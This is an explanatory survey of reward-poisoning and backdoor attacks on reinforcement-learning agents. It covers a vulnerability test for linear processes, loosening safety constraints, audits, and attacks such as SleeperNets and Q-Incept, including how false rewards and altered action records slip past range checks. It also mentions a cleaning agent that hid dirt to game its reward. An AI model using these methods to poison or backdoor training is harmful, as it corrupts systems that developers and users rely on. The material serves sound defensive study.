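For a range of caps, Zhang and colleagues leave open whether an attack can succeed, and the two-room example shows only that some environments resist attacks that make small changes to the rewards. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that determines whether any given linear Markov decision process is vulnerable to such attacks.

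In a linear process, each combination of state and action has a list of d numbers called features, written φ(s, a). The reward at step h of an episode is a weighted sum of the features:

r_h(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ_h

Here θ_h is a list of d weights. The probabilities of the next state are also linear in the features, so the Q-values under any fixed policy are weighted sums of the features too. The process is an ordinary table of separate entries if every combination has its own feature. When combinations share features, what the agent learns about one affects its estimates for others.

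A process is vulnerable with respect to a target policy if an attacker can make any no-regret learner follow that policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, while the attack cost, summed over all episodes, grows more slowly than T.

To find out whether this is possible, one looks for false weights θ† that make a number ε as large as possible under three conditions:

- In every state that the target policy reaches, the target action's Q-value under the false weights beats that of every other action by at least ε.
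- In those states, the false weights give the target action its true reward.
- The length of each list of weights, treated as a vector, is at most √d.

The gap, ε*, is the largest achievable ε. It measures how clearly an attacker could make the target policy look best without altering the rewards for following it. If the gap is positive, the process is vulnerable. If it is negative, the process is robust, because at least one alternative remains better than the target action whatever the attacker does within these conditions. A gap of zero leaves the target tied with an alternative, which Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also classify as robust.

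This search is a convex program, a type of optimisation problem in which any solution that can't be improved by small adjustments is the best overall. It is convex because the Q-values under the target policy vary linearly with the weights. Standard software can therefore solve it efficiently when the states and actions are finite in number.

The program as printed limits the size of the weights but omits the requirement, from the definition of the process, that rewards lie between 0 and 1. For the two-room example, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report a gap of −0.1, the 0.5 for staying minus the 0.6 for moving. This result holds only if rewards can't fall below 0. With only the limit on the weights, the reward for moving could be negative, and the attack would succeed.

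### Two actions with separate or shared features

The effect of shared features is easiest to see in a made-up task with one state and one step. Action A gives a reward of 1.0 and action B gives 0.5. Rewards must stay between 0 and 1, and the attacker wants the agent to choose B.

Suppose first that A and B have independent features, so that one weight sets A's reward and another sets B's. The attacker leaves B's weight at 0.5 and reduces A's to 0. B now leads by 0.5, and because this gap is positive, the attack works.

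Now suppose that the actions share a single feature, which is 1.0 for A and 0.5 for B, and that the true weight is 1. The attacker has to keep B's reward at 0.5, so 0.5 × θ† = 0.5 and the weight θ† must stay at 1. A's reward then stays at 1.0, the gap is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, and the attack fails.

An attacker who ignores the shared weight and reports 0 whenever the agent chooses A will have to keep falsifying A's reward. An agent that fits one weight to all its data always predicts twice as much reward for A as for B. Suppose it has chosen B 10,000 times for a reward of 0.5 and A 100 times for a false reward of 0. The weight that best fits these data by least squares is about 0.96. The agent then predicts 0.96 for A and 0.48 for B, so it goes back to A, and the attacker has to falsify the reward again.

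However, an agent that kept a separate average for each action would record 0 for A and 0.5 for B, and it would soon settle on B. The protection therefore depends on how the first agent generalises as well as on the task. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call a process vulnerable if attacks that need little corruption exist against every no-regret learner, so a single learner that resists is enough to make the process "intrinsically robust". Their proof uses one such learner, LSVI-UCB, which fits weights to the features and adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions. A learner that ignores the features may still be vulnerable in a process that counts as robust.

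### Why a positive gap makes the attack cheap

When the gap is positive, the attacker reports rewards calculated from the false weights whenever the agent departs from the target policy. When the agent follows it, the attacker reports the true reward. The false weights agree with the true ones on target actions, so the agent receives one consistent set of rewards under which the target policy is best. Measured by those rewards, each departure loses at least ε*, which limits how many there can be:

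number of departures ≤ regret / ε*

Suppose the regret is √T and the gap is 0.5. The agent then departs from the chosen behaviour at most 200 times in 10,000 episodes, and at most 2,000 times in a million. As a share of episodes, the limit falls from 2% to 0.2%. Since the attacker changes the rewards by a bounded amount for each departure, the total change also grows more slowly than T. With a gap of 0.05, the limits are ten times higher, at 20% and 2%. Any positive gap is enough in the long run, but a small one may not help an attacker much over fewer episodes.

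The proof for a negative gap is by contradiction. Suppose that an attack with little total falsification made LSVI-UCB follow the target policy in nearly every episode. The agent would observe the target actions so often that the falsification would be small by comparison, and its estimates for those actions would approach their true values. Since the agent still chose the target actions, its fitted weights would have to give them values at least as high as those of the alternatives. From those weights one could build a solution to the convex program with a gap of zero or more, but the gap was negative, so no such attack exists. The argument uses a version of LSVI-UCB that shrinks its weights towards zero more strongly than the original does. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues state that this version is still a no-regret algorithm.

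A process that is robust for one target policy may be vulnerable for a close variant. An attacker who would accept any of several actions in some states can search over all the resulting policies in one program if those policies visit the same states. Otherwise, the attacker has to test each policy separately.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also analyse an attacker who has to estimate the environment while attacking. Under additional assumptions, including a specific type of learner, the attack cost grows roughly as T to the power 3/4, where T is the number of episodes. Ignoring constants, that is about 32,000 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for growth at √T. If the attacker can't establish from its estimates that an attack is possible, the process isn't necessarily robust, because a different attack might still work.

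### Tests on learned versions of control tasks

Few realistic tasks are linear in any obvious set of features, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used contrastive representation learning (CTRL), a 2022 method in which neural networks learn features that make a task approximately linear. They applied it to three simulated control tasks, with a different target for the attacker in each. In Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot is supposed to run forwards as fast as possible, and the attacker wanted it to run backwards. In MountainCar, the attacker wanted the car to climb the opposite hill. In Pendulum, the agent is supposed to balance a pendulum upright, and the attacker wanted it held sideways at 90 degrees.

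CTRL involves chance, so repeated runs on the same task produced different features, some with a positive gap and some without. The researchers collected 100 cases of each kind and attacked them for up to 20,000 episodes. They judged success in two ways, by whether the running total of the attacker's changes levelled off and by whether the agent's policy approached the target.

| Task | Predicted vulnerable: attack succeeded (by cost / by policy) | Predicted robust: attack failed (by cost / by policy) |
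| --- | --- | --- |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% / 100% | 94% / 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% / 98% | 92% / 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% / 97% | 95% / 93% |

The predictions were mostly right, but errors were more common among the cases that the test classified as robust, where they matter most to a defender. In 5% to 12% of those cases, the attack did not clearly fail by one measure or the other. The policy measure is also imperfect. In their plots, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues measure the distance between two policies by comparing their neural networks' weights, but networks with different weights can behave alike.

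These results concern the learned representations, and the theorem doesn't automatically carry over to the original tasks. The same robot and target could be vulnerable under one set of learned features and robust under another, so the experiment can't establish whether Half-Cheetah itself is vulnerable. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say that no guarantee may hold for the original environment, and they hypothesise that the verdict approximately carries over. In their conclusion they make a stronger claim, describing the results as accurate predictions for the original environments. The failed attacks also don't show that every other attack would have failed. Only the theorem rules out other attacks that change the rewards little in total, and it requires a process that is exactly linear.

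Even where the theorem applies, a verdict of "robust" means only that a successful attack requires an amount of tampering that grows in proportion to the number of episodes. This is a real obstacle for an attacker who must intercept rewards one by one, but much less of one for an attacker who can edit the reward function, because a single edit, such as removing a penalty, affects every later episode.

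## How loosening a constraint differs from classic poisoning

Removing a penalty is one way to loosen a constraint. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) observe that most reward functions fit the pattern "do this task while not doing these other things". Classic poisoning, in which an attacker falsifies rewards to teach a chosen behaviour, can tamper with any part of that instruction, while loosening a constraint affects only the part about what not to do.

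In one example, two bridges lead to the agent's goal. The agent gets more reward for arriving sooner, and the lower bridge is quicker. In the real world a lion occupies the lower bridge, but the training simulator leaves the lion out, so the agent learns a route that leads into it. The reward for reaching the goal is correct throughout.

### Three ways to write a constraint

The simplest is **a penalty**. The designer subtracts a fixed amount p for each violation:

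reward = task reward − p × number of violations

Reducing the penalty p loosens the constraint, and setting p to zero removes the constraint. A designer may reduce p for an innocent reason. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) warn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* that very large negative rewards can destabilise training and even produce an agent that refuses to move.

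**A constrained Markov decision process** keeps the constraint separate from the reward. Each step has a reward and also a cost, and the designer sets a threshold d for the expected total cost. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual statement:

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J(π) is the expected return of the policy π, and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, with later costs discounted in the same way as later rewards. If d is zero and costs can't be negative, the agent must never do anything that has a cost. If d is positive, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, the agent may visit very costly states as long as it does so rarely enough. A 1% chance of a cost of 100 uses up as much of the allowance as a guaranteed cost of 1.

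This kind of constraint can be loosened either by raising the threshold d or by making the costs look smaller. If a meter reports only half of the true cost, a limit of 1 on the reported cost permits a true cost of 2, which has the same effect as doubling the threshold. With a threshold of zero, halving the reports has no effect because half of any positive cost still breaks the limit, so the meter would have to report zero.

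A written criterion states the limit in words. Yang, Hu and colleagues built HazardWorld, a set of simulated navigation tasks with more than 3,000 constraints that crowd workers wrote in plain English. Some cap the number of visits to a hazard, some set a minimum distance from it, and some forbid one thing only after another has happened. A neural network converts each sentence into a map of the forbidden squares and a number of permitted visits. In this system, softening the sentence means fewer forbidden squares or more permitted visits. The network could also loosen the constraint by misinterpreting an unchanged sentence. A language-model judge produces no such map, and a criterion in its rubric can lose force if someone rewords it, gives it less weight or drops it.

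The word "cost" has different meanings in this literature. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (Huang and Zhu, 2019), the agent's whole aim is to minimise its total cost, so a "cost signal" is a reward with the sign reversed, and an attacker who falsifies it poisons the objective. *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (Huang and Zhu, 2020) uses the word in the same way. Neither work studies tampering with the separate cost that measures a constraint, although both titles could suggest it. "Attack cost" has a third meaning, which is how much an attacker changes the rewards.

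### The Lagrangian

Many algorithms solve a constrained problem by turning it back into a problem with a single reward. They use an expression called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is never negative. For any given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The agent therefore maximises reward minus λ times cost, which is the penalty form with λ in place of p.

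The algorithm adjusts λ as training goes on:

new λ = old λ + η × (J_C(π) − d), or 0 if that is negative

The step size η is a small positive number. The multiplier rises while the agent exceeds the threshold and falls while the agent is below it. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) adapts the policy quickly to the current penalty and raises the penalty slowly until the constraint holds. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, note that an ordinary fixed penalty is the special case in which η is zero.

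*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls the multiplier at the solution a shadow price, the value of one more unit of the constrained resource. If the agent would have stayed well within the limit anyway, the shadow price is zero and a slightly looser limit gains it nothing. A high shadow price means the constraint holds the agent back a good deal, so the agent would exploit it as soon as somebody loosened it.

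The penalty and threshold forms are not always interchangeable. Ramirez and colleagues prove this with the problem of minimizing cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x below some limit between 0 and 1. With a penalty coefficient below 1, the best solution exceeds the limit. With a coefficient above 1, the best solution makes sin x zero, which raises cos x more than the limit requires. No coefficient gives the solution to the constrained problem.

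They found something similar when they trained a classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 penalty coefficients they tried hit the target, while an adjustable multiplier hit it with 15 of 20 step sizes. The classifier reached 84% accuracy when the multiplier hit the target, compared with 74% for the coefficient that came closest. They concede that a finer search might have found a coefficient that worked.

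### Two routes for a delivery robot

Suppose the delivery robot can take a short route that earns 10 for the task but crosses a forbidden garden, which carries a penalty of 8. That route nets 2, so the robot takes the permitted route, which earns 6. If the penalty were below 4, the short route would net more than 6 and the robot would cross the garden. The robot is a made-up example, and these results follow from the definitions above, not from a published experiment.

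Cutting the penalty from 8 to 5 doesn't change the robot's settled behaviour, but cutting it from 4.1 to 3.9 changes the route on every trip. The larger cut would look more serious in a log of the edits.

The threshold form responds more gradually. Suppose each crossing has a cost of 1 and the robot takes the short route on a share q of its trips. Its average task reward is 6 + 4q and its average cost is q. The robot will cross as often as the threshold d allows, so its best average reward is 6 + 4d for d between 0 and 1. The shadow price is therefore 4, which is also the penalty at which the two routes tie. With d at 0.25, the robot crosses on a quarter of its trips and averages 7. A fixed penalty can't hold it to a quarter, because the robot never crosses if the penalty is above 4, always crosses if it is below 4, and has no preference at exactly 4.

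An adjustable multiplier also changes what an intruder can achieve. Suppose that d is zero, η is 0.1 and the robot responds at once to each change. If an intruder resets the multiplier from 8 to 2, the robot starts crossing the garden, but each crossing adds 0.1 to the multiplier, and after about 20 crossings the robot returns to the permitted route.

If the intruder instead raises d to 1, every permitted trip lowers the multiplier by 0.1. After about 40 trips the multiplier falls below 4, the robot starts crossing, and nothing raises the multiplier again. The mechanism that corrected the first edit is what causes the robot to cross after this one.

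A classic poisoner who wanted the robot to cross the garden could leave the penalty alone and make the permitted route look worse. The table compares the two attacks. Each changes a reward by 4.1 whenever it acts. In both, the robot makes 10,000 trips, taking the permitted route 100 times before it settles on the short one.

| | No interference | Permitted route's reward cut to 1.9 | Garden penalty cut to 3.9 |
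| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Route the robot settles on | Permitted | Short | Short |
| Reported reward per trip, once settled | 6 | 2 | 6.1 |
| Task reward per trip, before any penalty | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| True reward per trip | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Trips with a false reward | None | 100 | 9,900 |
| Attack cost | 0 | 410 | 40,590 |

### What happens to the return

The two attacks do the same harm as measured by the true reward, which includes the original penalty, but they look different to someone watching the training run. Classic poisoning lowers the reported reward from 6 to 2, which might prompt questions, whereas loosening raises it slightly, as developers hope to see.

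The task reward rises under both attacks only because this poisoner wanted the short route. Another poisoner could have chosen a target policy that leaves the parcels undelivered. Loosening the constraint can't lower the task return of an agent that finds the best permitted policy. In the threshold form, every policy that met the old limit also meets the new one, so the best available task return is at least as high as before.

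The penalty form needs a different argument, since a penalty discourages behaviour without forbidding it. Let A be the best policy under a penalty of 8 and B the best under some lower penalty p. Write J for a policy's task return and C for its expected number of violations. Because each policy is best under its own penalty:

J_A − 8C_A ≥ J_B − 8C_B

J_B − pC_B ≥ J_A − pC_A

Adding these gives (8 − p) × (C_B − C_A) ≥ 0, so B breaks the constraint at least as often as A does. Rearranging the inequality for B gives J_B − J_A ≥ p × (C_B − C_A) ≥ 0, so B's task return is at least as high as A's. Lowering the penalty therefore never reduces the best policy's task return or its violations.

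Both derivations concern the best policy, which a real learner may not find. A constraint can help a learner by steering it away from options that would waste its time, and without that help the learner might also do worse at the task.

Classic poisoning usually lowers the return, and sometimes that is the attacker's only aim. One of the aims that Huang and Zhu formalise is to maximise the agent's true cost minus the cost of the attack to the attacker. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *PNAct* that backdoor attacks mostly lower the reward too, and they designed one that leaves the reward intact and raises the safety cost instead.

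An experiment with a simulated cleaning robot shows that the reward may not reveal a missing constraint. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, placed an agent on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The agent could carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. Its main reward came from a sensor that counted squares with no visible dirt, including any with a rug. Trained on this reward alone, the agent hid two patches of dirt and delivered none. Another agent was trained with an added penalty of 2 for each patch it hid or was still carrying at the end. It hid none and delivered two. The sensor showed 23 in both cases, one short of the maximum.

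The penalty may not explain the whole difference between the agents, because the penalised agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. Both agents began with four dirty squares and ended at 23, but Osei gives the sensor's total gain as 2 for one and 3 for the other. Although the comparison used only one layout, it is still a fair illustration of how similar a sensor-based reward can look with and without a constraint.

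### Where an audit would find the change

Loosening a penalty does not change the rewards for compliant behaviour, because a trip with no violations never incurred the penalty. An auditor who rescored a stored set of permitted trips would still get 6 for each and would find nothing wrong. The same check would expose classic poisoning, which lowers the reward for each of those trips to 1.9.

Checking the trained robot's own trips gives the opposite result. A classic attack such as the one in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (2020) doesn't change the target action's reward, so once the robot has learned to cross the garden, every reward it receives is correct. The loosened penalty makes every reward too high by 4.1, so an auditor with a copy of the original reward would find the discrepancy on the first trip.

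So a useful audit has to score both kinds of behaviour, including forbidden trips that a well-trained agent would not make. For example, a tester could run the robot's reward function on a made-up garden crossing and check that the score is still 2.

This pattern depends on how the designer wrote the constraint. The medical rubric imagined earlier gave points for including a dosage warning, with no penalty for omitting it, so cutting that criterion's weight lowered the compliant answer's score. Rescoring old compliant answers would reveal that change. If the rubric had instead used an equal penalty for omitting the warning, it could have produced the same ranking, but loosening the penalty would not have changed the compliant answer's score.

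Raising the threshold in a constrained process doesn't alter the reward or the cost of any single trip, so an auditor can't detect the change by scoring trips and has to check the threshold itself. Ramirez and colleagues regard explicit thresholds as an advantage because people can check and dispute a stated limit, and raising it visibly changes the problem. Reducing a penalty coefficient also relaxes a requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. In one of their examples, which required at least half of a neural network's parameters to be zero, finding a suitable coefficient took seven training runs, so one more adjustment would hardly stand out.

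The advantage is smaller when the threshold also depends on technical convenience. Anwar and colleagues, for instance, wanted a hard constraint but had to use a very small positive threshold, because no policy could have met a limit of zero under their learned cost function.

Anwar and colleagues' main method, which infers constraints from the behaviour of an expert who respects them, suggests another check. If the expert keeps taking the longer bridge although the quicker one gives more reward, something must rule out the quicker one. Similarly, if an agent suddenly stops giving up task reward, the constraint that made it do so may be gone. In the robot's case, the task reward jumps from 6 to 10. This is only a hint, since the robot might have found a better permitted route. Violations after training don't prove tampering either, because a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data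 and still break it on new data, as Ramirez and colleagues note.

### Loosening without a target policy

Much of the theory of reward poisoning starts from a target policy that the attacker wants the agent to follow. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* penalizes the attacker for the size of every change to a reward and adds a fixed penalty for every step on which the agent departs from the target. Someone who deletes the garden penalty may have no target in mind. They may want faster deliveries, or just a simpler reward function. Without a target, the penalty for departing from it has no meaning.

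Attackers who loosen a constraint also need to know very little. Huang and Zhu sort attackers by what they can observe, from an "omniscient" one, who knows how the environment works and the true cost of every action, to a "blind" one, who observes nothing. To make the smallest change that works, a classic attacker must know that the robot's routes are worth 6 and 2. A blind attacker with permission to edit the file can set a penalty to zero, and the robot then learns whichever violation earns the most reward.

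Loosening a constraint is convenient, but it gives the poisoner much less control than classic poisoning does. Deleting the penalty changes nothing if the permitted route is also the better one for the task. If crossing the garden earned only 5 before any penalty, the robot would still take the permitted route for 6. If there were several forbidden areas, the robot would choose among the newly available shortcuts according to the task reward, regardless of which one the poisoner preferred. A poisoner who needs one exact behaviour therefore can't rely on loosening, unless the task reward already favours that behaviour.

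Both poisoning and loosening a constraint can be done without a target policy. A poisoning attacker may only want to raise the agent's true cost, but still has to work out which false signals would do that. Someone loosening a constraint can instead let the task determine how the agent behaves.

### Why the attack cost keeps growing

Classic attacks keep the total change to the rewards small by putting the false rewards on behaviour the agent gives up, whereas loosening puts them on behaviour the agent ends up choosing. In the robot's case, the person responsible made one edit on one day, but it changed the reward by 4.1 for every crossing, which adds up to about 41,000 over 10,000 crossings and 4.1 million over a million.

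This attack is inefficient by the standard that Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, among others, use, which requires the total change to the rewards to grow more slowly than the number of episodes. Their convex program excludes the attack because it requires the target action to keep its true reward. Suppose that no reward in the robot's task could fall below 2. A poisoner could then bring the permitted route level with the short one but no lower. The task would count as robust, even though cutting the penalty to 3.9 would still send the robot across the garden.

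### Is loosening just another change to the reward?

There is a good case that loosening a constraint needs no separate treatment. Reducing a penalty from p to p′ adds (p − p′) × the number of violations to the reward at each step. If the violations depend only on the state, the action and the next state, this is a fixed attack as Zhang and colleagues define it. Researchers have also already studied attacks that edit the reward function once, before learning. According to *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), earlier work had concentrated on attackers who poison the reward function first and leave the agent to plan with the result.

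Huang and Zhu's theorems apply to the robot directly. They call an attack "stealthy" if it always reports the same false value for the same state and action. A loosened penalty meets that definition, and they prove that Q-learning still converges under any such attack with bounded values. They also give an exact condition for the agent to learn a chosen policy. Applied to a single choice between two routes, it requires the permitted route's reported cost to be higher than the short route's. In their notation, a reward of 6 is a cost of −6, so the condition is:

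−6 > −(10 − p)

This gives p < 4, the same answer as before.

Their safety guarantee also holds for loosening, but it is cautious because it assumes an attacker who can change more than the one penalty. They define a "robust region" around the true costs, within which no falsification can produce the target policy. Its radius is (1 − γ) times the distance from the true Q-values to the nearest ones that favour the target. If the robot's choice has no later steps and distance means the largest single change, the radius is 2, because an attacker could lower one route's cost by 2 and raise the other's by 2. An attacker who changes only the garden penalty has to move it by more than 4.

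All this supports treating a loosened penalty as a kind of reward poisoning whenever an attacker is responsible. The main weakness is in how the theory measures attacks. Huang and Zhu suggest measuring the difference between the true and false cost tables as an alternative to adding up the changes over time. Both attacks on the robot then have a size of 4.1, since each changes one entry. This is closer to the effort involved, but it still overstates the effort of a simple edit. If the garden covers 40 squares and the penalty applies on each, changing one constant alters at least 40 entries.

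Both measures of attack cost fail when the edit loosens a threshold. Raising d from 0 to 1 changes no entry in the reward table or the cost table, so both measures give an attack cost of zero, even though the robot goes from never crossing the garden to crossing it on every trip. The theory can cover this edit if the multiplier's fall from 8 to just under 4 is counted as a change to the reward, but then the attack cost keeps growing, as it does for the loosened penalty.

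An attacker here is limited by access to the settings, which neither measure captures. A method that enforces constraints also doesn't necessarily check them. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, points out that Constrained Policy Optimization, a method for keeping costs within set limits during training, assumes that the designer has specified the constraints correctly. If someone raises a threshold, such a method will enforce the raised one.

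## Experiments with poisoned rewards in simulated tasks

In a simulator, researchers can train two agents that differ only in whether someone falsified their rewards. If they repeat the runs often enough to account for chance, they can attribute any difference in what the agents learn to the false rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues predict from a task's features whether an attack can work, but in most experiments researchers attack an agent and measure the result. Early experiments tested how much corruption an agent could tolerate. Many researchers have since studied backdoors.

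### Reversing the reward for reaching a goal

Some tasks give a reward only when the agent reaches a goal. In *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards*, Majadas, García and Fernández (2021) tested what happens when an attacker sometimes reverses the sign of that reward.

The experiments used 50 grids of 20 by 20 squares. The grids contained obstacles, and goals worth 0.25, 0.5 or 1 lay 20 to 25 steps from the start. Whenever the agent reached a goal, the attacker changed the reward from positive to negative with probability p. The attacker had no target policy and knew nothing about the agent.

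In the first set of experiments, the agents learned undisturbed for 1,000 episodes, by which time they could reach a goal. The attack then began, falsifying about three in ten goal rewards (p = 0.3). Every agent's performance fell sharply within a few episodes. Agents that usually took the action with the highest Q-value and seldom acted at random partly recovered, but those that used softmax, which gives actions with higher Q-values a higher probability, did not. When p was above 0.4, every learned policy failed.

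A calculation based on the average reward would suggest a higher breaking point. Reversing the sign of a share p of the goal rewards multiplies their average by 1 − 2p, which is 0.4 when p is 0.3 and 0.2 when p is 0.4. Scaling every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, so reaching the goal should remain worthwhile until p reaches 0.5.

The agents probably failed earlier because of how they learned. Each update moved a Q-value one-eighth of the way towards the latest evidence. If the last move before a goal has a Q-value of 1, six false rewards of −1 in a row reduce it to about −0.1. Moves that lead nowhere have a higher value, zero, so the agent stops going to the goal. It then gets no more true rewards that could correct the mistake. The chance that six particular visits all bring false rewards is 0.07% when p is 0.3 and 12% when p is 0.7.

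Majadas and colleagues found that an attacker who falsifies rewards more often needs fewer false rewards in total, a result they call counterintuitive. When the probability p of falsifying a reward was 0.3, the attacker needed more than 1,000 false rewards to ruin some of the policies. At 0.7 it needed fewer than 400, and it needed the fewest when it falsified every reward. More frequent attacks ruin the policy sooner, and once the agent stops reaching the goal, there are no rewards left to falsify.

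Among agents that took random actions at a fixed rate, those with low rates were the most robust. The most robust agent overall, however, began by acting entirely at random and steadily reduced its rate of random actions to zero over 5,000 episodes. When p was below 0.3, it took only a few more steps to reach a goal than an unattacked agent, even if the attack began in the first episode, but it also failed when p was 0.5 or higher. A plausible explanation is that early random actions keep bringing the agent back to the goals by chance, so one unlucky run of false rewards can't keep it away.

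These results come from small grids and one learning algorithm, so the exact thresholds may not apply elsewhere. Researchers still use sign reversal. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026) simulates a wireless network in which an attacker reverses or shrinks the reward whenever the agent has recently been doing well. Other researchers have looked for changes that are harder to recognise as false. Wu and colleagues report that shifting rewards in time can slow learning substantially even when the system verifies their timestamps.

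### Rewards that follow the agent's learning

An agent with a backdoor performs normally until it observes a trigger, such as a small checkered patch in the corner of the screen, so the attack is harder to notice than one that stops the agent from reaching its goal. The attacker wants the agent to respond to the trigger with one particular action, called the target action.

Early backdoor attacks on deep reinforcement learning used fixed rewards. TrojDRL (2019) inserted a trigger into some of the agent's observations and set the reward to +1 if the agent took the target action and −1 otherwise. This worked well on several Atari games, but Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) prove in *SleeperNets* that no fixed reward works for every task.

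In one counterexample, the target action ends the episode with a single bonus, while refusing it brings one penalty but lets the agent go on to collect later bonuses. An agent that looks far enough ahead will refuse. In the other, a longer route passes more triggers and earns more bonuses, so the agent learns to take it even though the shorter route is better, and its normal performance suffers.

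SleeperNets adjusts each false reward to offset the rewards the agent expects afterwards. Suppose a trigger appears in a driving task where braking leads to future rewards worth 20 and accelerating leads to 5. Ignoring discounting, a bonus of 1 for accelerating and a penalty of 1 for braking change the totals to 6 and 19, so the agent still brakes. If the attacker instead subtracts each action's expected future rewards from its immediate reward, both totals become zero, and a bonus of 1 is enough to make accelerating the better choice. A second adjustment, to the reward just before the trigger, leaves the values of ordinary situations unchanged.

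Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on six tasks: two Atari games, a car-racing game, merging on a motorway, steering a simulated robot car and trading bitcoin. They measured success by showing the trigger at every step of an episode and recording how often the agent took the target action. SleeperNets scored 100% on all six, and its agents' normal returns were at least 96.5% of those of unpoisoned agents. TrojDRL scored between 57% and 99.8%, and BadRL, a later attack with fixed rewards, between 0.2% and 99.3%.

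The attack needed to alter very little of the agent's experience. The trigger appeared in at most 0.5% of observations in the driving and robot tasks and 0.005% in the trading task. In the game Breakout, the actual share fell to 0.001% because the attacker paused whenever the success rate reached 100%. Each trigger led to changes in two rewards, so the share of false rewards was up to twice the share of observations with the trigger.

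The comparison somewhat favours SleeperNets. For each attack, Rathbun and colleagues report the best result among the settings they tried, and they tried six settings per task for SleeperNets but only two for each rival attack. They also tested the rival attacks without some features that require more access, such as forcing the agent's actions during training. In the car-racing game, the success rate of SleeperNets ranged from 22% to 100% depending on the setting, and a real attacker might have only one training run to get the settings right.

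An attack with a 100% success rate may still do little harm. In the trading task, the target action was to bet everything on a fall in the price of bitcoin. An agent that did so once could reverse the bet the next day, so it would risk only one day's price change.

### Keeping false rewards within the natural range

In the driving example, the attacker has to give a reward of −20 for braking. If the task's true rewards all lie between 0 and 1, anyone can tell that −20 is false without knowing about the attack. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea acknowledged this weakness in 2024 and suggested that a developer might find such attacks by looking for outliers.

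Rathbun, Oprea and Amato returned to the problem the following year. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a detector that flags any reward below the task's minimum or above its maximum. It never raises a false alarm if the developer knows the true limits. In the Atari game Q*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, the unrestricted attacks produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. Many training programs also routinely clip rewards to a narrow range, usually to keep learning stable, and this shrinks poisoned rewards even when no one is looking for them.

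The driving attack fails when poisoned rewards must stay between 0 and 1. The attacker can give at most 1 for accelerating, for a total of 6, and no less than 0 for braking, for a total of 20, so braking still has the higher total. Rangi and colleagues' two-room example has the same obstacle.

The 2025 study retested SleeperNets and TrojDRL on seven tasks, with false rewards that had to stay within the range. It also introduced Q-Incept, an attack that can work within that range. The table gives success rates at the higher of the two poisoning levels tested for each task, alongside the 2024 results.

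| Task | SleeperNets, any reward (2024) | SleeperNets, within range (2025) | Q-Incept, within range (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakout | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robot car | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Q*bert | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Pacman | not tested | 11% | 100% |
| Motorway merging | 100% | 1.5% | 62% |
| Network defence | not tested | 0.1% | 93% |
| Frogger | not tested | 0% | 100% |

The drop is most striking in motorway merging, where the trigger appeared in 10% of training steps in 2025, twenty times the earlier limit. TrojDRL fared similarly, scoring 99% on Breakout, 54% on the robot car and less than 25% on the other tasks. Results also varied a good deal between training runs, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points over five runs for SleeperNets on Q*bert.

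The earlier attacks therefore still work in some tasks. Rathbun and colleagues think Breakout is easy to poison because a single action seldom matters. The target action there was to stay still, which a player can often do for several steps without losing anything. In Frogger, one wrong move can end the attempt, and a bonus of 1 can't make up for that. The design of the reward also matters. Rewards in motorway merging are never negative, so an attacker who keeps to the task's normal range of rewards can't penalise the agent for ignoring the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that designers might use features like this to limit backdoors.

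Q-Incept gets around the limit by altering the stored record of the agent's actions as well as its rewards, so that a good outcome appears to have followed the target action. In the driving example, the agent brakes and earns 20 points, but the record is changed to show that it accelerated, so accelerating appears to have earned them. When the researchers left this step out of the network-defence test, the attack's success rate stayed below 5%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a range limit weakens attacks on rewards alone, but it gives much less reason to think that the limit protects against an attacker who can edit the whole training record.

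A range check also can't detect false rewards that fall within the original range. If the delivery robot receives a separate reward of −8 for entering the garden, reducing the penalty to 3.9 changes that reward to −3.9. This is well inside the original range, so the check would miss the loosened constraint.

An attacker can harm a learner even by raising the reward for good behaviour, if the new reward is outside the range the learner was trained on. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes a small grid task in which the attacker concentrated on squares near the goal. In one training run, the attacker raised the goal's reward from 2 to 3. The learner, a neural network trained beforehand on many similar tasks, had never encountered a reward of 3, and it settled on a square with a low reward instead. After another round of training, the same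 change no longer affected it. This is only a single illustrated case.

### A backdoor that breaks a safety limit

Guo and colleagues planted a backdoor in agents trained under a separate cost limit, without changing the reward, the cost signal or the limit. Their attacker controls the training process, as an outside company would if a customer paid it to train the agent.

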